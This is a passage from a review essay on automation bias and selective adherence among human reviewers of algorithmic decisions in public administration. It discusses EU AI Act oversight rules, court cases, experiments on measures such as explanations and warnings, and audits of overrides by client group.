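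Even this slight influence changed whom participants favoured. Without a program, they favoured women. With the fair program, this preference disappeared. The generic program, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. Reviewers can therefore reject almost half of a program's advice and still reproduce its bias, so a low rate of agreement does not show that oversight is working.

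Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair program to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic one more often when its preferences matched their own. However, participants' preferences counted just as much without a program, which suggests a simpler explanation than selective adherence. People who prefer men will agree with a program that prefers men more often than others do, even if they never look at its advice. The data fit an account in which the participant's preference and the program's influence decisions separately and their effects add up. Applicants whom both disfavour do worst, as they would under selective adherence.

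The experiment also shows that a program can be legally wrong without being inaccurate. In the researchers' tests, the generic programs were right about 91 per cent of the time and the fair ones about 85 per cent, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate data to test on. A reviewer who cared only about accuracy had no reason to reject the generic program. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a related difficulty using an example from other researchers. A provider promises that its hiring program will select candidates from a minority group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The program invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the promise, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result stand may have automation bias or may have judged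 that one person is too small a difference to matter.

In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a program. These 13 volunteers cannot be taken to represent all 1,411 people, but their answers suggest that some reviewers allow discrimination because they think the organisation wants it. Making reviewers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 aims to do, would not change that belief.

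### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Green argues that oversight rules do harm beyond failing to catch errors. Because a person has the last word, an authority can introduce a tool it would otherwise have had to defend, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the score's errors and biases, so it required a written warning about them and the use of judicial discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and when it does, its errors affect sentencing too. He overstates the contradiction, since a court can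 let a score tip borderline cases while forbidding judges to rely on it alone. But the court had no evidence that judges could follow such a rule.

In another of his examples, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A careful detective who reviewed 100 matches from such a system, rejecting nine in ten of the wrong ones and accepting all the correct ones, would still accept about 10 wrong matches and 4 correct ones. Most of the people she pursued would be innocent, so the better remedy would be to stop using the system.

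The first reply to Green is that officials do catch errors. He concedes this for Allegheny County, and the later randomised trial in Wisconsin found that judges made fewer mistakes than the score alone would have made. In both places, officials had information that the tool lacked. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine points out that human operators have stopped self-driving cars from causing accidents, but it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

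Green's claim that oversight rules encourage authorities to adopt bad tools is also harder to test than his claim about errors. He supports it with court cases, official statements and press reports. No experiment has compared the tools that authorities adopt with and without such rules, and an authority without them might introduce the same tool with no reviewer. Green does not propose removing reviewers. He wants an authority to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

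Others defend human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. A person can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit on a form, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants gave an average score of 75 out of 100 to the statement that a person should always monitor important algorithmic decisions, although monitoring had made their own predictions worse. The researchers could not tell whether participants were unaware of the loss or thought it worth accepting. These reasons justify having a person in the process, but not presenting that person as a safeguard against errors.

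### When does a reviewed decision still count as automated?

Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation Bias in Public Administration*, criticize how legal systems divide decisions into fully automated ones and human ones, and rely on the human ones for fairness and quality. They argue that human decisions cannot be trusted to provide these because of automation bias, so the division puts many decisions in the wrong category.

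Their argument relies on automation bias more than the experiments with officials support. Dutch civil servants followed software less often than they followed consultants, and American bail judges often overrode a score and were usually wrong to do so. But the legal point does not depend on automation bias. An official who defers to the software undermines the assumption that human decisions ensure quality, and one who overrides it badly, or overrides only the advice she dislikes, undermines that assumption just as much.

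In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap between decision support and automated decisions in a case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks use to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if it depended decisively on an automated score, even if the person responsible could have decided otherwise. Article 22 can therefore cover some of the decision-support systems that, according to the University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, fall outside it. An authority could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties, make its reviewers aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

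Selective adherence would complicate this test. In the invented example above, the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the wrong outputs that fit her views and 40 per cent of the others. The score is close to decisive for claimants she distrusts and much less so for everyone else. A court that looked only at her average acceptance rate would miss that her review was a formality for the claimants she distrusts.

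Another outline from the same research project, the University of Hagen's *Verifizierbarkeit als minimale Anforderung für Human Oversight*, treats verifiability as the minimum requirement for oversight. It lists how hard the system's output is to verify, how able the user is to verify it, and the working conditions. It calls these factors non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. The experiments fit this well. Caseworkers who had to judge a chatbot's suggestions from memory followed good and bad chatbots about equally often, and Sele and Chugunova's participants had nothing to check the estimates against. More competent reviewers would probably not have helped much in either case.

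Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that, because the AI Act names only automation bias, providers may steer reviewers towards rejecting too many outputs. Suppose that stronger warnings raised both of the invented reviewer's catch rates by 10 percentage points, and her rate of wrong overrides from 5 to 10 per cent. With 60 errors that fit her views, she would catch 40 errors instead of 30, but the total number of wrong decisions would rise from 115 to 150. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk on purpose because they prefer human mistakes to decisions made by machines.

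### How much can a few invented cases prove?

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that, until recently, the evidence on automation bias came from fields other than public administration. Experiments with officials now exist, but they still use very few cases.

| Study | People | Cases per person | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, third study | 1,345 civil servants | 1 | No |
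| Skeem and colleagues | 340 judges | 1 | No |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | Up to 3 | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | 12 | For performance, not for fairness |
| Sele and Chugunova | 292 people, mostly students | 20 | Yes |
| Gosciak and colleagues | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | 45 | Yes |

Testing more respondents reduces the error from chance differences between people, but not the error from the choice of case. Suppose the share of officials who reject a wrong score varies from file to file, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher who tests one file on a million officials will know the share for that file almost exactly, but her estimate for files in general will have a margin of error of about 39 points either way. With 25 files, the margin falls to about 8 points. Cases seemed to differ in the police experiment, where advice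 against officers' professional judgement barely changed their choices in the burglary case but changed them by 17 points in the stabbing case, though the groups were small enough for chance to explain part of this difference.

None of the three studies of public officials in the table used cases with a known right answer, so none measured whether officials correct errors. They still give lawmakers some reason to doubt that a human reviewer always protects people against a faulty program. One good counterexample would disprove that assumption, and the study of American judges comes close to providing one, because a risk assessment shifted their sentences in opposite directions for a poor and a better-off defendant. The studies do not show how often review fails in a particular welfare office, or whether a given tool would do better without human review.

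Showing that automation bias influenced a particular decision is even harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely be enough evidence, because establishing a bias usually takes many observations. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, use time stamps to check whether a reviewer spent too little time on each file.

Experiments with a no-advice condition could help such a witness. In the earlier example of 900 officials, 30 per cent decided wrongly after wrong advice from an algorithm, and 10 per cent did without advice. If the wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer, it caused two-thirds ((30 − 10) / 30) of the wrong decisions in the first group, so a claimant could argue that it more likely than not caused the mistake in her case. If 15 per cent had decided wrongly after the advice instead of 30, the share would be one-third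 and the argument would fail. She would also have to persuade the court that her file and her official resemble those in the experiment.

Much therefore depends on who has to produce the evidence. A claimant who must prove that a reviewer failed can seldom do so with the research available. If an authority had to show in advance that its reviewers catch the program's errors, as Green proposes, it would face the same shortage of evidence, and many tools now in use would have to wait until the authority had tested its own staff on its own files.

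## Which measures help reviewers to catch errors?

No published experiment appears to show that any measure makes officials better at catching an algorithm's errors. Most of the evidence comes from lay people, and measures that lead them to reject more wrong advice sometimes lead them to reject more correct advice as well. Most of these measures target deference, and very few researchers have tested a remedy for selective adherence.

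| Measure | Tests on officials or former officials | Tests on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Having to justify the decision | No published result with algorithmic advice | Less automation bias in one study |
| Explanations | No better decisions | Mostly no better decisions |
| Judging before seeing the advice | None known | Better first judgements, mixed results for final ones |
| Considering the opposite answer | Less anchoring, without an algorithm | Helped when the software was wrong, but not overall |
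| Warnings | None known | Fewer errors within one short session |
| A second opinion | None known | Less wrong advice accepted, more right advice rejected |
| A lighter workload | Less discrimination in some cases, without an algorithm | None known |

### Having to justify the decision

People who know in advance that they may have to explain a decision tend to look for weak points in their reasoning before they make it. Psychologists call this expectation pre-decisional accountability. It could reduce deference, because a computer's recommendation is a poor explanation on its own. It could also reduce selective adherence if the official has to explain why a score convinced her about one claimant but not about another. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that this kind of accountability reduced automation bias.

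Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed their follow-up to the teacher-contract experiment to test whether accountability also reduces selective adherence. Their conference abstract contains the hypothesis and design but no results, and they do not appear to have published any. In 2024 they still listed accountability among the remedies that researchers should test.

Testing whether accountability removes the gap between the two surnames requires a very large sample, because the gap was only 3.7 percentage points among citizens. Even if accountability removed it entirely, researchers would need nearly 2,000 people in each of four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A smaller experiment could easily miss it. Among civil servants the gap ran the other way, so they may have no prejudice against the minority teacher for accountability to remove.

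An online vignette experiment and a classroom experiment tested the effects of accountability on decisions made without algorithms. The results tentatively supported the idea that accountability for general standards makes people put more effort into a decision, but not the idea that accountability for specific standards makes decisions more impartial.

Much probably depends on which decisions officials have to justify. Requiring reasons both for accepting the software's output and for changing it would remove the imbalance that the Polish job centre clerks faced. Officials may also overestimate how much the public will blame them for disagreeing with an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples and found no support for the blame patterns they expected, whether a judge agreed with an algorithm or not. But clerks usually worry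 about their supervisors, and surveys of the public do not show how supervisors react.

### Explanations

An explanation should reveal when the software has reasoned badly, so that the reviewer looks more closely. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that earlier experiments had failed to show this benefit, but argues that explanations can help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) suggests that one reason for the failures is that some people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent and do not assess what the explanation contains. Short explanations also made no difference to the serving Dutch police officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment.

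Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested fuller explanations at Delft University of Technology. They recruited 180 lay people and, because serving officers were reluctant to take part, 12 Dutch police officers who had retired in the previous five years. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place on a map for police to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's recommendation and made a final choice. Some participants got no explanation of the recommendation, and others got one in text, pictures or both. It covered the factors behind the recommendation, the AI's confidence and a similar past case.

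Retired officers who saw explanations with both text and pictures gave the AI an average trust rating of 61, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. The 12 officers were spread over four groups, so the average of 61 comes from about three people. Among lay people, the type of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

No type of explanation helped either group judge when to follow the AI. The officers chose the right place in about four of the eight rounds and the lay people in about three. The researchers had set the right answers in advance, making the AI right in four rounds and the notes in five. A participant who always followed the notes would therefore have done better than the average of either group.

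The explanations did not remove selectivity either. Half the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation, and Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that officers used the AI to confirm their professional judgement. An explanation can make this worse by giving an official who already agrees with the advice another reason to stop looking. A hard-to-follow explanation can also increase deference. Twelve of the lay participants said they accepted the AI's answer in such cases because checking it was too much work. Explanations are more likely to help if they point to something the reviewer can check quickly, such as a particular bank statement.

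### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Many systems show officials the software's assessment and ask them to confirm or change it, so officials never state an independent view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Officials who must record their own answer before seeing the software's cannot take the easiest shortcut, which is to accept its assessment without making their own.

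*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps reviewers to judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. The participants were 150 lay people in Spain. They read seven witness statements in each of three invented criminal cases and rated the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave a correct assessment in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

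In the third case, 66 per cent of the participants who judged it before seeing the wrong assessment were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the assessment first. When the first group then saw the assessment and were asked to confirm or change it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer. In the other group, 34 per cent did so at the same step, a difference that chance could explain.

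Wrong AI advice can make a reviewer's decision worse even when the reviewer doesn't accept it. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong answer, but of the 74 who had made their own judgment before seeing it, 32 ended up at "medium", halfway between the answer the evidence supported and the AI's (calculated from the published counts). An authority that counts only how often reviewers accept or override the AI will miss this effect.

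A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases with clearer evidence, and the advice was wrong in three of them. As before, people who judged a case before seeing the advice made more accurate first judgements. After seeing the advice, 31 per cent of them were right in all three misleading cases, compared with 30 per cent of the other group.

Other experiments with lay people gave better results. *To Trust or to Think* compared two ordinary kinds of explanation with three designs that force people to think. Its 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Agudo and colleagues report that participants who answered before seeing a wrong recommendation followed it less often and performed better, but no group avoided automation bias completely. In Green and Chen's experiment on risk scores, people who estimated first were the most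 accurate and showed the smallest racial gap in the score's influence.

Recording a first judgement might still make officials less willing to change it. An official who has written "no fraud" has a position to defend, and may dismiss a correct flag that she would otherwise have considered. If the record makes her stick to her first answer every time, she no longer defers, but she also gains nothing from software that is more accurate than she is. The smaller racial gap that Green and Chen found is evidence against this effect, but their participants had no professional view to protect. No experiment appears to have tested whether recording a first judgement changes how readily officials accept congruent and incongruent advice.

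Even if the record does not improve any decisions, it shows what the official thought before the software could influence her, which is missing from most authorities' files. The authority could then see, for example, if officials who had written "no fraud" changed their minds when the software flagged the claim for 40 per cent of minority claimants and 15 per cent of the others.

### Considering the opposite answer

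Reviewers can also argue against the answer they favour. This exercise reduced anchoring among British public managers and employees in the most relevant test on officials, but that test involved no algorithm.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who review a language model's answers. In the first, 192 online participants answered difficult two-choice questions and could discuss each question with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. They knew it was usually right. Half of them first had to read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made participants more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but not overall.

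A measure that makes reviewers more doubtful of a model can help them catch its errors without improving their overall accuracy. If the model is right on three questions in four, a loss of 3 percentage points in reviewers' accuracy on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of 9 points on those it gets wrong. With such a model, the measure improves overall accuracy only if the gain is more than three times the loss.

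In the second study, participants saw long answers from the same model and could check them online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to research its claims, but this did not help overall. Participants in both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A rule that officials must "check" an output may therefore do little to catch errors if they look mainly for evidence that supports it.

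Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on such reviews. They found that the reviewers had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. The call workers in Allegheny County also had knowledge that their model lacked.

The bias in these studies was a belief that the model is usually right, whereas a caseworker may have a belief about the claimant. Asking for counter-arguments could help with that bias too, provided that officials are asked when they agree with the software. If an authority asks for them only when an official wants to override the software, the exercise won't help her catch errors that fit what she already believes.

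### Warnings, training and public failures

A warning is the simplest measure, and the AI Act's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias resembles one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted tissue samples from fictional patients by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples, including ten of a type it always got wrong.

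In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of these samples. Students who had read that 80 per cent of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20 per cent, and those who had read that 20 per cent were wrong misclassified 13 per cent. The two statements mean the same, but only the one about errors produced a statistically clear improvement over no information, and only in the second half of the task. The students without any information followed the AI most, even though they estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, close to the true 17.

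A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also helped in the second experiment, which had 198 online participants. It lowered the error rate on samples with wrong AI advice from about 30 to about 17 per cent. In the third experiment, participants with the AI and a warning still misclassified 32 per cent of such samples, compared with 4 per cent for those who worked without the AI, so the warning reduced the harm of the wrong advice but did not remove most of it.

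These experiments test deference to software rather than selective adherence, because nobody has a prior opinion about an invented disease. A general warning that software makes mistakes might not reduce selective adherence and could even increase it, since an official can recall the warning only when she dislikes the output.

Training may also work only in part. Skitka's lesson reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less, though an early failure can also make people too reluctant to use it. A public failure may have the same effect, as the benefits scandal perhaps did on Dutch civil servants.

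None of these effects has been shown to last more than minutes. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off after the 60 samples and asked participants to sort 25 more. In their second experiment, participants who had received the warning repeated the AI's mistake in about 14 per cent of the relevant samples, compared with 28 per cent for the others, but the whole session took only about 14 minutes. A caseworker who sees the same warning every morning may soon stop reading it, and no experiment has followed officials for long enough to find out.

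### A second reviewer and a lighter workload

A colleague who checks the decision might catch errors the first reviewer missed, but in Skitka's simulator a second crew member made no difference, perhaps because both looked at the same aid. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion. Participants accepted the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its right advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When they could decide for themselves when to ask another person, they sometimes accepted less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. But people who ask only when they have doubts will not ask about advice that fits their views, so letting reviewers choose when to ask is unlikely to help against selective adherence.

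Whether a second reviewer catches errors also depends on which cases they see. In Catalan prisons, a second reviewer must approve any change an official makes to RisCanvi's rating. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the program in 3.2 per cent of cases. The second reviewer therefore sees few files, and none of the wrong ratings that officials accept. The rule also gives officials another reason to agree with the program. Sending the second reviewer a random sample of accepted ratings would address both problems.

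Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person decide first, then having the AI give a second opinion to warn of possible human errors, with an external auditor or a committee settling any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. It would not catch errors that the official and the software share, which are the errors that selective adherence lets through.

Reducing reviewers' workload is a simpler step, supported by research on both automation bias and prejudice. Tired or hurried people rely more on shortcuts, such as scores or stereotypes. Andersen and Guul found in 2019 that a lighter workload reduced discriminatory decisions by frontline staff in some instances. Their study did not involve algorithmic advice, but it is one of the few on selectivity among public employees.

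### Auditing overrides by client group

An authority can check its records for selective adherence instead of trying to prevent it in each reviewer. The first step is to compare how often officials reject the same output for different groups of clients, much as Albright did with Kentucky judges.

| | Minority claimants | Majority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flags that officials reject | 50 | 150 |
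| Wrong flags left, if the software made 50 and 150 errors | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong flags left, if the software made 200 errors in each group | 150 | 50 |

In both scenarios, officials reject three times as many flags on majority claimants as on minority claimants. In the first, they make no errors. In the second, they leave three times as many honest minority claimants as honest majority claimants under suspicion. Override rates by group can suggest a problem, but they cannot show which scenario is true.

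The authority therefore also has to re-examine some of the flags that officials accepted. It could draw 200 of them at random from each group and give the files to staff who see neither the flag nor the claimant's name. In the first scenario, these staff would find no wrong flags. In the second, they would find about 32 among the minority claimants and 12 among the others, a gap that chance alone would produce in fewer than two of every 1,000 audits.

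Such an audit measures both deference and selectivity, and it does not depend on officials admitting to either. But the authority needs data on its clients' backgrounds. Data protection law restricts the use of such data, and the Dutch tax authority's handling of nationality shows why. Staff who re-examine the files may also recognise a client's group from an address and share their colleagues' prejudices. Because an audit comes after the decision, the people concerned benefit only if the authority reopens their cases. No experiment appears to have tested whether officials become less selective when they know that someone will compare their overrides.

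### Testing officials and software together

Green proposes that authorities should show in advance that their oversight works, which requires testing the staff and the tool together. Staff could decide past cases with known outcomes, some with the software's advice and some without. The results would show how often staff reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones.

About 100 wrong outputs are enough to estimate the first rate to within 10 percentage points. To detect selectivity, the authority needs 100 errors that fit a common prejudice or professional assumption and 100 that do not, which would still only measure the gap between the two groups to within about 14 points. Twenty officials could each handle ten of these errors. But if the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, it would take 4,000 cases to collect 200 natural errors. The authority can save time by planting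 extra errors, but staff who see too many of them may become more alert than they would be at work.

The mix of cases can also affect how accurately people judge them. Some systems decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that such systems can send people mostly one kind of case. In its experiment, 226 participants classified 150 images of galaxies that a program had passed on. Participants whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than participants with a balanced set, apparently because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. A fraud officer who receives only suspicious files might likewise start to clear some of them because they expect a mix. The test should therefore use the same mix of cases that the software will send.

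A test before a tool is introduced also cannot show what happens once staff are used to it. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls for testing whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure, and for monitoring over-reliance once a system is in use. An authority could do both by mixing a few past cases with known errors into the ordinary workload every few months, as long as it corrects the decisions before they reach anyone.
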